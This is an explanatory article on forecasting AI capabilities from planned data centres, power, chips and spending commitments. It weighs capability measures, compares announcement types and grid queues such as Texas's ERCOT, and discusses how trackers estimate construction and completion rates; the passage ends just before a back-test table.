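# Forecasting AI capabilities from planned chips, data centres, power and data

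## What it means to forecast from plans instead of past results

Forecasting AI capabilities means estimating what AI systems will be able to do. Most forecasters use trend extrapolation, in which they measure a capability over several years, fit a line to the measurements and extend the line. An input-based forecast starts with the things that go into an AI system (computing power, data, electricity, money). The forecaster estimates how much of each input developers will have, then applies a rule that links those amounts to capability. A forecast from plans is an input-based forecast whose estimates come from what companies, utilities and governments say they will build.

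Epoch AI, a research organisation, has forecast AI capabilities by extrapolating from past results on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each major model a single score. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem in writing before they answer), the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without that ability. Extending the line gives a score of about 170 on 1 January 2027, with a 90% prediction interval of 166 to 176 for the next record-setting model. The calculation uses the scores and release dates of 13 models, and no data on chips or power stations.

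*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) is an input-based forecast. It starts from OpenAI's own projections of its computing budget up to 2030, as reported in the press, and converts the dollars into arithmetic operations. On those projections, growth in computing slows from about 2028. If the old trend continued, AI systems would by 2029 succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person a month. With the slowdown, the date moves to 2033.

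### From an announcement to a capability

Compute is the amount of calculation that someone uses or has available. Forecasters count it in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication, and they count the capacity of a chip or a data centre in FLOP per second. Getting from a press release to the compute behind a new model takes a string of multiplications:

*effective training compute = announced capacity × share of it running by the date × FLOP per second from each unit × share given to training × seconds of training × algorithmic gain*

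Capacity can be announced in money, gigawatts of power or number of chips, and each needs its own conversion. Forecasters also estimate the completion rate, which is the share of announced capacity that will be running by a given date, allowing for projects that are delayed or never open. The developer divides the resulting physical capacity among training new models, running experiments and serving users (inference).

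It is easy to overlook how a company divides its chips between pretraining and other uses, and a forecaster who does so can count every chip correctly and still misjudge the size of a training run. Until 2025 each new GPT model took roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before. To keep up that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025) reports estimates by Josh You of Epoch AI that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI calculation, at the start of that year, and that a run of this size would take at least 200,000 of them and probably more, or around half the company's chips, for three months. But one estimate had inference, or running trained models, taking 44% of the compute, and experiments needed chips too. Epoch estimates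 that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, although OpenAI was adding capacity quickly.

The algorithmic gain reflects improving methods, so the same result takes fewer operations each year. Effective compute accounts for this by measuring the physical compute that a given level of performance would have required with the algorithms of a base year. Whitfill and colleagues put the improvement at about 3.5 times a year. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP achieves what would have taken 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP with the previous year's methods. If the developer also triples its physical compute, effective compute rises by a factor of 10.5.

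Predicting capability from effective compute still requires a rule estimated from past models. Whitfill and colleagues use one in which capability, on their chosen measure, grows in proportion to the growth rate of compute.

Forecasters reasoned this way before many building plans were available. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, summarised in *Forecasting*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, used the human brain as a guide to how much computation intelligence requires. Cotra estimated the compute needed to train a comparable network under six hypotheses, ranging from what one brain performs between birth and adulthood to the whole of evolutionary history, and asked when a developer could afford it. The report gave a roughly 50% chance by 2055 of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In 2022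 Cotra moved the median to about 2040. The Direct Approach model, published by Epoch AI in 2023, replaced the brain with a scaling law, a fitted formula for how prediction error falls as models and datasets grow. It multiplied projected investment by the computation a dollar buys, and then by algorithmic progress. Its default settings gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030, though Epoch warned against reading the output as its considered view. Both models projected their inputs from historical growth rates, not from sites under construction.

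### Three measures of capability

A forecaster also needs a measure of AI capability to predict. Three measures are common, and each has gaps that matter when the forecaster extends it several years ahead.

A model's **50% time horizon** is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. To estimate it, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, runs each model on more than a hundred tasks, estimates how long a skilled person needs for each, and fits a curve of the chance of success against task length. GPT-5's 50% time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that the figure describes how hard the tasks are, and that models usually finish them several times faster than people do.

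The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, all self-contained and nearly all less messy than real work. In a January 2026 note, Thomas Kwa of METR estimated that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. Kwa also stressed that the measurements are imprecise. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the human times come from a very small and biased sample of people. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the measure is least reliable for the most capable models, which are the ones a forecaster would start from.

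**The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)** combines 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score, because a single benchmark stops distinguishing between models once they score near the maximum. Epoch AI works out which benchmarks are harder by comparing the results of models that have taken more than one, and a model earns a higher score by doing well on the hard ones. On this scale Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The index doesn't show what a further 10 points would let a model do, so a forecaster has to convert the score back into expected results on particular benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) adds that the ECI, like time horizon, leans towards programming and mathematics, where developers have concentrated their efforts and a computer can check the answers. Progress in other areas may be slower.

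**Pretraining loss**, also called log-perplexity, is the measure closest to the inputs. It records how badly a model that has only been pretrained predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gave values, measured on the company's own code, of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that had begun to produce groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI acknowledges that developers' figures can't be compared because they use different test data, that a loss doesn't correspond to any particular task, and that nobody knows the lowest possible value. Loss also misses everything that happens after pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observes that the figure barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models became far more capable.

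### Why anyone would start from plans

Large data centres take one to several years to build, so much of the capacity that will come into use over the next year or two is already on order or under construction. Outsiders can count a good part of this capacity, but forecasts that only extrapolate from past results don't use that information.

There is also a causal argument for forecasting from plans. Time horizon and compute have both grown exponentially since 2019. If growth in compute produced much of the growth in capability, then extending a straight line through past results implicitly assumes that compute will keep growing at the same pace. If compute growth speeds up or slows down, capability growth should too.

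Simple arithmetic sometimes shows that a trend must slow. Making a model a hundred times larger every two years requires capacity to grow tenfold each year, which You called unrealistic in the Transformer article. Doing so every three years still requires almost fivefold annual growth. Epoch AI's Direct Approach had to cap spending on training runs, which had been growing so much faster than the world economy that simply extending the trend led to single runs costing many times the world's annual output. Budgets and construction schedules can show a forecaster a slowdown well before a trend reaches such impossible levels.

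Forecasting from plans instead of past trends makes more difference for later milestones. Whitfill and colleagues projected that a one-month horizon would arrive four years later than the trend implies at 50% reliability, and seven years later at 80%. The delay is longer at 80% because that horizon is always the shorter of the two, so it has further to grow after the compute slowdown begins. For milestones due before 2028, the same projections give nearly the same date as the trend.

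### Erdil's argument against judging by current abilities

Ege Erdil (2025) criticises extrapolation more broadly in *What AI can currently do is not the story*. He argues that most of the economic value of future AI will come from tasks that present systems cannot do at all, so there is no trend to extrapolate for those tasks.

Erdil's evidence is several forecasts that went wrong. In 2013 the economists Frey and Osborne wrote that computers could take over a task only if a programmer could write rules for every contingency, but deep learning systems have since performed tasks nobody has written rules for. Later that decade, economists described AI as a technology that lowers the cost of prediction, just before models that generate text and images came to dominate the field. The AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could and could not do omits programming, mathematics, image generation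 and reading comprehension.

Erdil mainly argues against a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would add about 0.7% to output over ten years. The estimate assumes that language models could affect about 20% of tasks and that automation would be profitable for 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. Labour makes up half the cost of these tasks, so saving 30% on labour cuts their cost by 15% and raises productivity on them by about 17.6%. Multiplying 4.6% by 17.6% gives 0.8%. Erdil accepts this as a fair figure for a technology that amounts to better language models, but denies that this is all AI will be in ten years.

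Instead of extrapolating, Erdil proposes reasoning from what the brain needs: about 10^15 FLOP per second to run, 10^24 FLOP to train over thirty years of life, a human lifetime's data, and a learning algorithm that evolution found with far less than 10^45 FLOP of search. Developers can already match everything on that list except the algorithm. If the compute needed to find it is equally likely to fall at any power of ten between what the field has used so far (at most 10^30 FLOP) and 10^45, a thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover three of the fifteen remaining powers of ten, which gives a 20% chance of finding it. Erdil halves this to allow for model uncertainty, giving a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030, but says the true figure should be significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

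The number deserves less weight than the argument because it depends almost entirely on the upper bound. With a bound of 10^35 instead of 10^45, the same reasoning gives 60%. The historical cases are also a slightly odd fit, since Frey and Osborne's mistake was to assume that future systems would be of the kind they knew, not to extend a fitted growth rate. Erdil mentions a closer comparison in passing. In 2012 Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far the field had come in twenty years, extended their answers, and put human-level AI a century or more away. In 1999 Ray Kurzweil combined an estimate of the brain's computing power with the historical improvement of chips and predicted human-level AI in 2029. Kurzweil's date now looks much better than Hanson's.

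Erdil concedes that extrapolating from past results is often more reliable for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level. Forecasts based on inputs also have trouble predicting new abilities. OpenAI says it was not at all clear beforehand which capabilities would appear at which level of loss, so even with a perfect forecast of compute and loss, forecasters would have had to guess when AI would be able to do research mathematics.

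### What speaks for the trend line

Each factor in the chain adds error. If a forecaster knows five factors to within a factor of 1.5 either way, their product is uncertain by a factor of about 2.5 either way if the errors are independent, and 7.6 if they are all in the same direction. Converting compute to capability adds more uncertainty. Extrapolating a capability trend avoids these steps, because past scores already reflect growth in chips, research staff, data and methods. The forecaster only has to assume that their combined effect will continue as before.

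Trend lines are also easy to test. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series and checked how well they predicted the rest, mostly six months ahead. Testing a forecast from plans in the same way would require a record of what companies had announced by each past date and what happened to those plans.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* is the hardest evidence to reconcile with forecasts based on counting chips. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes its main findings (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). Since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. It thought that Anthropic's use of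 AI in its own research probably accounted for most of the current speed-up, but with considerable uncertainty.

A forecast that took Anthropic's chips as given and assumed algorithms would improve at their historical rate would have been too low. A trend line fitted in October 2025 would also have been too low, but the forecaster could have refitted it as new scores came in, without knowing what caused the acceleration. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their model rules out such acceleration by assuming that only experimental compute limits the search for better algorithms, so extra research labour, human or artificial, would not speed it up. After METR's findings, anyone forecasting from plans has to let the rate of algorithmic improvement vary and find evidence for that rate outside the construction schedules.

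## Kinds of announcement and how firmly each one commits anyone

A forecast from plans starts with announced capacity, but announcements differ enormously in what it would cost the company to back out. A chief executive can drop a pledge made on a stage for almost nothing, while a company that has signed a 30-year lease may owe rent even if it no longer wants the building. A total that mixes the two doesn't mean much, so a forecaster has to sort announcements before adding them up. The table lists them roughly from cheapest to most expensive to abandon.

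| Kind of announcement | Who publishes it | What backing out costs |
|---|---|---|
| Headline pledge | Companies, often alongside politicians | Embarrassment |
| Letter of intent | The companies that sign it | Very little, since the terms are still open |
| Request for a grid connection | Grid operators, usually as a regional total | A study fee, sometimes part of a deposit |
| Capital spending guidance | Listed companies, with quarterly results | An awkward call with investors |
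| Lease or long-term purchase contract | Listed companies, as totals in their filings | Years of minimum payments, or a negotiated exit |
| Permit | State and local agencies | The application costs and the time spent |
| Equipment order | Rarely anyone, though suppliers report their backlogs | The prepayment and the place in the queue |
| Construction under way | Developers, and anyone with a satellite image | Whatever the developer has spent on the site |
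| Powered and running | Operators and utilities | Most of the investment |

The best-known headline pledge is Stargate, which OpenAI, Oracle, SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX announced in early 2025 as a $500 billion venture with an initial target of 10 gigawatts (GW). According to MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* (2026), the partners have since halted plans for sites in Britain and Norway and decided against expanding the flagship site in Abilene, Texas.

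Letters of intent are only a little firmer. In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI announced one for at least 10 GW of Nvidia systems, and Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion as the capacity was installed. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) group such letters with press releases and property filings, none of which they consider binding "in any meaningful sense". Their employer, SemiAnalysis, sells a rival data centre forecast, so it has a reason to criticise people who count announcements.

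Capital spending guidance is what a listed company tells investors it expects to spend in a year on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips. The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI* reports that Meta raised the lower end of its 2026 guidance, which is now $130 billion to $145 billion. Meta can change the range every quarter, but guidance is still more reliable than a pledge because it covers a short period and investors soon see the actual figure.

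Signed contracts are expensive to leave. Meta has committed to several hundred billion dollars of data centre leases that have not yet begun, some of which run for 30 years. Contracts with utilities can be nearly as hard to leave. Pennsylvania's regulators have drawn up a model tariff under which a large customer signs for at least five years after a period of three to five years in which its demand builds up. The customer owes minimum charges even if it ends the service (K&L Gates, *Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission Adopts Model Interconnection Tariff For Large Load Customers*, 2026). A signed grid contract therefore ranks with the leases, as a much firmer commitment than a request for a connection.

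A permit allows a developer to build or run equipment within set limits but doesn't oblige it to do either. In November 2025, New Mexico received air permit applications for two gas-fired plants that were to power Oracle's planned Stargate campus there. Oracle withdrew both applications in April 2026 and applied to use fuel cells instead. One of the withdrawn applications listed 34 turbines from two manufacturers, "depending on availability for purchase", so the developer had evidently not secured them. Buyers who have secured on-site power equipment now commonly prepay 10 to 15%, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. If one of them drops out, the manufacturer passes the slot to the next buyer, so a cancelled order may reduce one company's capacity without reducing the total.

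Even construction can stop. Epoch AI's *Methodology* records that Microsoft paused the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025, although by that November Epoch AI was forecasting that the whole site would be running by September 2027. Abilene is a good example of capacity that is already running. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) reports that satellite images from September 2025 showed two buildings there that were probably in full operation.

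The table's order is not strict. A permit costs far less to abandon than a 30-year lease, but it comes after leases because it ties the plan to a particular site and design. Contracts and guidance are better evidence of how much a company will spend, while permits and building work are better evidence of where and when the capacity will appear. Knuhtsen and colleagues consider a project past the speculative stage once the developer has secured at least two, and preferably all three, of land, a source of power and permits.

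### The Texas queue

In April 2026 the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the state's main grid, was assessing more than 410 GW of requests from large users, over 87% of it for data centres. The grid's record demand was about 85 GW. According to Texas Public Radio's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy* (2026), a company only had to fill in an information form to join the queue. ERCOT had to include these requests in its planning, and its preliminary forecast was for a peak demand of 368 GW in 2032, which ERCOT itself says is wrong.

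Texas had already passed a law to make connection requests more expensive. Senate Bill 6, in force since June 2025, covers sites of 75 megawatts (MW) or more. The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) lists its main requirements: a study fee of at least $100,000, proof that the applicant owns, leases or otherwise controls the land, and a financial commitment towards the power lines. Applicants must also disclose any similar request elsewhere in Texas that might lead them to drop this one, because developers seeking the fastest connection can request the same capacity in several places.

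These sums are small compared with the cost of the projects. A 1 GW data centre costs roughly $30 billion to build, so a $100,000 fee will deter only developers without funding. ERCOT later asked for security of $50,000 per megawatt, or $50 million for the same site, but under the law a developer who withdraws gets back any part of the security it doesn't owe.

Knuhtsen and colleagues write that speculative filings began to slow once the law introduced a real filter. The total still rose to 438 GW in June 2026 and 474 GW by late July, when the record peak had risen to 91 GW, according to POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026). This is partly because the law left the details to the state's Public Utility Commission, which did not adopt its connection standards until 18 September 2026. The March draft had included a non-refundable fee of $50,000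 per megawatt (Blumrosen, *Public Utility Commission Of Texas Issues Proposed Rules For Large Load Interconnections*, 2026). The commission dropped the fee from the final version and extended developers' deadlines for switching on (DiGangi, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*, 2026).

What did thin the list was ERCOT's decision to study projects together in a first group called Batch Zero. Applicants had to post the $50,000 per megawatt by 10 July and submit technical studies, and ERCOT planned to check a sample for equipment purchase orders, land agreements and construction contracts. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* gives the September result:

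| ERCOT's classification | Projects | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Top tier ("base load") | 204 | 66.4 GW |
| Second tier ("studied load") | 158 | 127.9 GW |
| Excluded from Batch Zero | 373 | 302.2 GW |

Only 13% of the capacity that ERCOT sorted reached the top tier. Developers of excluded projects can apply for the next batch, which should open in summer 2027, according to Texas Energy Report's *PUC Approves ERCOT's Batch Zero Process for Connecting Large Electricity Users* (2026). A place in the top tier is conditional and doesn't mean that anyone will build. ERCOT was still asking developers for leases, deeds and permits when KERA News published *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026). Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit on 3 August, and ERCOT then stopped approving new connections for data centres of 75 MW or more. At the end of November there was no public sign that it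 had resumed, and its reports on the audit are due on 10 December.

A forecaster who needs a Texas figure today would do better to start from 66 GW than from 474 GW, and to treat even 66 GW as a high estimate, since it equals almost three-quarters of the grid's record demand. Queue totals will also become harder to compare between regions. According to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026), six other American grid operators have each proposed their own rules for large users, often including deposits and readiness tests. A queue may shrink because the operator started charging for places, even though companies will build just as much as before.

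### How one data centre turns into several

Three companies often have a reason to announce the same building. At Abilene, Crusoe develops the site, Oracle rents it and supplies the computing, and OpenAI uses it, so all three can truthfully describe the capacity as theirs.

Companies also tend to quote the largest size a site might ever reach. Cloudburst, a developer in San Marcos, Texas, announced a 1.2 GW campus in February 2025, of which 50 MW was to open in 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues found that some public estimates listed the full 1.2 GW for 2026, 24 times what the company had planned for that year.

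A site's stated power can be its IT power, which is the electricity its computers can draw, or its facility power, which also includes cooling and losses. Epoch AI puts facility power at typically about 1.3 times IT power. Companies don't always say which they mean, and a forecaster who mistakes facility power for IT power will overestimate the number of chips by about 30%.

Suppose a developer announces a campus of "up to 1,200 MW" of facility power. A cloud company leases all of it and announces 1,200 MW of new capacity, and an AI lab that rents from the cloud company announces 1,200 MW of its own. Only a first phase of 400 MW is under construction.

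| Step | Capacity |
|---|---|
| Add up the three announcements | 3,600 MW |
| Count the campus once | 1,200 MW |
| Keep only the phase under construction | 400 MW |
| Convert to IT power (divide by 1.3) | 308 MW |

The capacity announced in the press releases is almost twelve times the computing load under construction. The remaining 800 MW may well be built later, and a forecaster can list it separately with a lower probability. The practical rule is to match every announcement to a physical site and count the sites. An AI lab that announces capacity without naming a location may be describing buildings already listed under someone else's name.

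Spending commitments can also be counted twice. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic account for more than $1 trillion of the roughly $2 trillion in orders that the big cloud companies have signed but not yet delivered. The cloud companies lease buildings and buy chips to fill those orders, so adding the labs' promised spending to the cloud companies' own commitments would count many of the same data centres twice.

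### What is in the $3 trillion

In October 2026 Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion in future spending commitments at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. These are contractual obligations from the companies' financial reports, so they are fairly firm, but they are a much weaker guide to how much AI capacity will open in any given year.

IT之家's *AI 基建掀起军备竞赛* (China) and Capital's *Giganții tehnologici au angajat peste 3.000 de miliarde de dolari* (Romania) report Bloomberg's breakdown. Future leases come to $1.3 trillion, and other purchases, including equipment and energy, come to $1.9 trillion. Alphabet has committed more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times its figure a year earlier. Meta has committed more than $800 billion, just under half of it for data centre leases that have not begun, with payments spread over up to 30 years.

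Spread evenly over 30 years, $400 billion of leases would cost about $13 billion a year. The payment schedules of the other contracts matter just as much, but the headline total does not show them. Morales, in *Big tech spends more than USD1 trillion on AI infrastructure*, puts planned spending for 2026 alone at $745 billion. Treating the $3.2 trillion as a single year's budget would therefore overstate annual spending by a factor of more than four.

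Some of the money has nothing to do with data centres. Meta's figure includes consumer hardware from its Reality Labs division, and Alphabet's and Amazon's include content licences. But Bloomberg left out existing debts and leases already in force. The companies define their commitments differently, and Microsoft's purchase figures date from June, so an outsider can't simply subtract the irrelevant parts.

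Totals from other counts aren't comparable with this one either, and the difference between any two of these totals is not a growth rate. In July The Next Web reported a total of $2.4 trillion for four companies. In August Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) reported a Morgan Stanley estimate of about $3 trillion for seven companies, plus $770 billion in debts and leases already on their balance sheets. Morgan Stanley's seven include Nvidia, whose commitments to its suppliers partly pay for chips that the others have promised to buy.

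### Checking a site from outside

Company filings give dollar amounts but seldom locations, so researchers studying an individual site combine them with permits and satellite images. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites are too coarse to show equipment, but they are frequent enough to show when land was cleared and roofs were closed. Commercial images with pixels of 50 centimetres or less show the rows of backup generators, electrical substation and extensive cooling equipment that distinguish a data centre from a warehouse. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared such images with company statements for one site in the United Arab Emirates and another in Memphis, and found that official timelines and permits were not reliable on their own.

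Air-quality permit applications also show what a developer intends to install. Diesel generators pollute, so in the United States a site with backup generators normally needs a permit, and the application gives their number and size. Developers have often bought enough generators to run the whole site, and in those cases multiplying the number by the size gives an estimate of the site's peak power. Epoch AI warns that this method is becoming less reliable for the largest AI sites, where the backup may cover much less than the full load. Applications can also contain blueprints and the number of buildings planned, and tax agreements with local governments sometimes give more detail.

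For equipment already in place, Epoch AI works backwards from the cooling. Nearly all the electricity that a computer uses ends up as heat, so a site's capacity to get rid of heat indicates how much power its computers can draw. Using the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, Epoch AI fitted formulas that predict a unit's capacity from visible features such as the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space the unit takes up. An analyst identifies the type of unit in an image, counts the units and calculates:

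*IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead*

*facility power = IT power × peak PUE*

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of facility power to IT power at full capacity. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better evidence.

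At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the images show seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the site lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW. Cooling capacity is between IT power and facility power, so with a peak PUE of 1.2 the computers could draw roughly 175 to 210 MW.

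Few sites can be checked this neatly. According to the product specifications, true cooling capacity could be half or double the prediction. Where Epoch AI had another figure to compare with, such as an estimate from the number of chips, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of that figure. But Epoch AI had tuned the model on those same figures, so it could be less accurate for new sites. More broadly, Epoch AI estimates that its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For an estimate of 300 MW, that gives a range of about 214 to 420 MW, with a one-in-five chance that the true value lies outside it.

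Several independent sources can narrow a power estimate. Epoch AI had six for Abilene, which gave between 139 and 190 MW of facility power per building, and it settled on 147 MW. Misidentifying the cooling equipment can distort an estimate far more than any error in the formula. When Epoch AI first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Fairwater for cooling towers, the model returned 1.5 GW, which was implausible for a building of that size. The model doesn't cover Amazon's standard data centres, which have no obvious fans outside.

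Satellite images can't show the chips inside a data centre. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that this limits what images can reveal about computing power, because the type and number of chips and the power they consume are so hard to determine. The Federation of American Scientists accepts this limit but defends using images to check construction and make broad estimates of capacity. Images also don't show who a building's tenants are, and the contracts that divide it between a cloud company's customers are often secret. Epoch AI's database is also incomplete. Epoch estimates that on 3 December 2026 it held 46% of the world's installed AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%, and most of the sites it lists are in the United States.

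## How much announced capacity arrives, and when

Once a forecaster has a list of real sites, the next step is to estimate the completion rate. Several research firms publish rates that appear to contradict each other, but much of the conflict comes from different definitions. Some firms count projects and others count gigawatts, and "late" can mean three months behind schedule or a slip into the next calendar year.

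### What the trackers found

Sightline Climate, which sells data on energy and infrastructure projects, tracks 777 data centre projects of more than 50 MW announced since January 2024. Latitude Media and Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* covered its first report on them in early 2026. A Financial Times story in April used data from SynMax, which sells analysis of satellite images. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction sites* summarises that story. Business Report's *The US data center boom isn't dying* gives SynMax's later outlook for 2027 and figures from another data firm, IIR Energy.

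| Firm and date | What it counted | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Sightline, early 2026 | 110 projects due in 2025 | 26% late, with work running into 2026 |
| Sightline, early 2026 | 140 projects due in 2026, at least 16 GW worldwide | 5 GW under construction; 30 to 50% of projects likely to be late |
| SynMax, April 2026 | US sites due in 2026 | About 40% at risk of slipping by more than three months |
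| IIR Energy, August 2026 | 37 GW of US capacity due in 2027 | 20 GW with no land cleared |
| SynMax, August 2026 | US capacity due in 2027 | Completions in the low 20s of GW |

Only the first row reports an outcome, and it counts projects, so a 60 MW building counts the same as a 1 GW campus. Sightline expected delays to be worse in 2026 because developers had planned the 2025 projects two or three years earlier, before the current shortages of labour and equipment. Up to 11 GW of the 16 GW due in 2026 showed no sign of construction, and a typical build takes 12 to 18 months. If all 11 GW had missed the year, 69% of the capacity due would have been late.

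Very little of this was outright cancellation, since Sightline had recorded only nine cancelled projects. Building can also speed up even when many projects are delayed. Nearly 6 GW opened in 2025, a record, and if only half of the 16 GW opened in 2026, that would still be a third more than in 2025.

SynMax puts the median time from land clearing to completion at about 18 months, so a developer who began clearing land on 4 August 2026 would normally finish in February 2028, too late for the 2027 total. By that August date, developers had started 17 GW of the 37 GW on IIR Energy's list. If all 17 GW opens on time and the 2027 total is 22 GW, then 5 GW of the 20 GW not yet started, or a quarter, must also open in 2027. In that case, 59% of the capacity on the full list would open that year.

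It is not always clear how much of a campus was due by a given date. Tom's Hardware describes Oracle's 1.4 GW campus in Shackelford County, Texas, as due in the second half of 2026. Images from early April showed six cleared plots with building work on only one, and SynMax thought even the first building would more realistically arrive in 2027. OpenAI and Oracle both replied that the work was on schedule. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) explains how the two sides could disagree. The developer, Vantage, had promised only the first building for late 2026, and Epoch AI expected the whole campus at the end of 2028. The 2026 date was also for handing the building to the tenant, who would still have to get it running. Listing the campus as 1.4 GW due in 2026 would make a delay to one building look like a gigawatt of missing capacity.

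The latest broad total is from the end of November 2026, when Epoch AI's database covered 99 AI data centres with 15.7 GW of IT power, or 20.4 GW of facility power. This total measures existing capacity and doesn't show what share of planned capacity was built. Epoch AI has widened its coverage from 13 sites a year earlier, so comparing the two totals would greatly exaggerate growth.

### Why Sightline and SemiAnalysis disagree

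By April, headlines based on Sightline's estimate were saying that half of the data centres planned in America for 2026 faced delay or cancellation. Knuhtsen and colleagues responded for SemiAnalysis in June. They say that Bloomberg, using Sightline's data, reported about 12 GW due in the United States that year, with about 5 GW under construction. SemiAnalysis counted more than 5 GW being built by the two largest cloud companies alone, on their own sites.

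SemiAnalysis argues that Sightline mainly tracks big public announcements, many from developers with no record of building data centres, and that most of the supposedly late capacity was never going to open in 2026. SemiAnalysis's model puts such projects in 2028 or later. Its forecast for the end of 2026 had therefore changed little in six months, by about 1% for the largest companies' own sites in North America and by less than 5% for colocation (data centres that a developer builds and leases to others).

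The share of announced capacity that opens on time depends heavily on which announcements are counted, as an invented example shows. Suppose developers have announced 20 GW for a given year. Of this, 8 GW is at sites with land, power and equipment, and 90% of it opens on time. Developers have done little more than announce the other 12 GW, and 5% of it opens on time.

| What counts as due | Capacity due | Opens on time | Completion rate |
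|---|---|---|---|
| Every announcement for the year | 20 GW | 7.8 GW | 39% |
| Only the well-advanced sites | 8 GW | 7.2 GW | 90% |

One firm could report that 61% of capacity was late and the other that nearly everything was on schedule, yet their forecasts of what would open would differ by only 0.6 GW. A forecaster could mistakenly combine the rate from one row with the capacity from the other. Multiplying the capacity on a carefully filtered list by 39% would discount the speculative projects twice. If the forecaster instead multiplied the capacity in a list of press releases by 90%, they wouldn't discount those projects at all.

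A list of announcements can be almost any length. Aterio (2026), another firm that sells data centre data, counted 169.65 GW of American capacity announced during 2025. That is about 28 times what Sightline says opened worldwide that year, although most of the announced capacity was planned for later years.

But the choice of denominator explains only part of the dispute. The two firms also disagree about the fact of how much capacity was under construction. SemiAnalysis is probably closer to the right figure, because large companies often build sites on their own land without announcing them publicly, and a tracker that starts from announcements will miss some of those sites.

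SemiAnalysis's argument from its own stable forecasts is weaker, because a forecast can stay the same for six months and still be wrong. Knuhtsen and colleagues also say they "successfully predicted" that the cloud company CoreWeave would have 1.7 GW of active power at the end of 2026, but they wrote this in June, when they could show only that their number matched CoreWeave's guidance. SemiAnalysis has also been too optimistic before. In 2025 it thought that Colossus 2, xAI's second data centre in Memphis, might go from 200 MW to a gigawatt in about three months, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*, but it took at least six. Both Sightline and SemiAnalysis sell this kind of data, so each gains if customers think its list is better.

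SemiAnalysis's histories of individual projects are more useful than its totals, because outsiders can check the dates. In March 2025 the developer DataOne promised the cloud company Nebius 25 MW by July, 50 MW by September and 100 MW by the end of the year at a site in New Jersey. The walls went up fast, but the electrical and cooling equipment took much longer. In mid-December about 25 MW was running, a quarter of the year-end target, and SemiAnalysis thinks the first 50 MW was complete in January or February 2026. DataOne had planned to build that phase in four months and took ten or eleven, which is still very fast for the industry.

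Core Scientific, a newer operator, similarly missed a target of delivering 250 MW to CoreWeave by the end of 2025 after problems with permits, weather and a redesign for new Nvidia chips. Sightline, too, found the most delays among smaller and newer companies.

### A back-test on five large sites

In November 2025, Epoch AI published a testable forecast naming five American sites that would probably reach 1 GW of facility power in 2026, with a month for each. Its current site pages mostly list IT power, so the table below converts this to facility power using the ratios in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The ratio is 1.2 or 1.4 depending on the company, and the table shows both results where the choice matters. For Abilene, it uses 147 MW per building.

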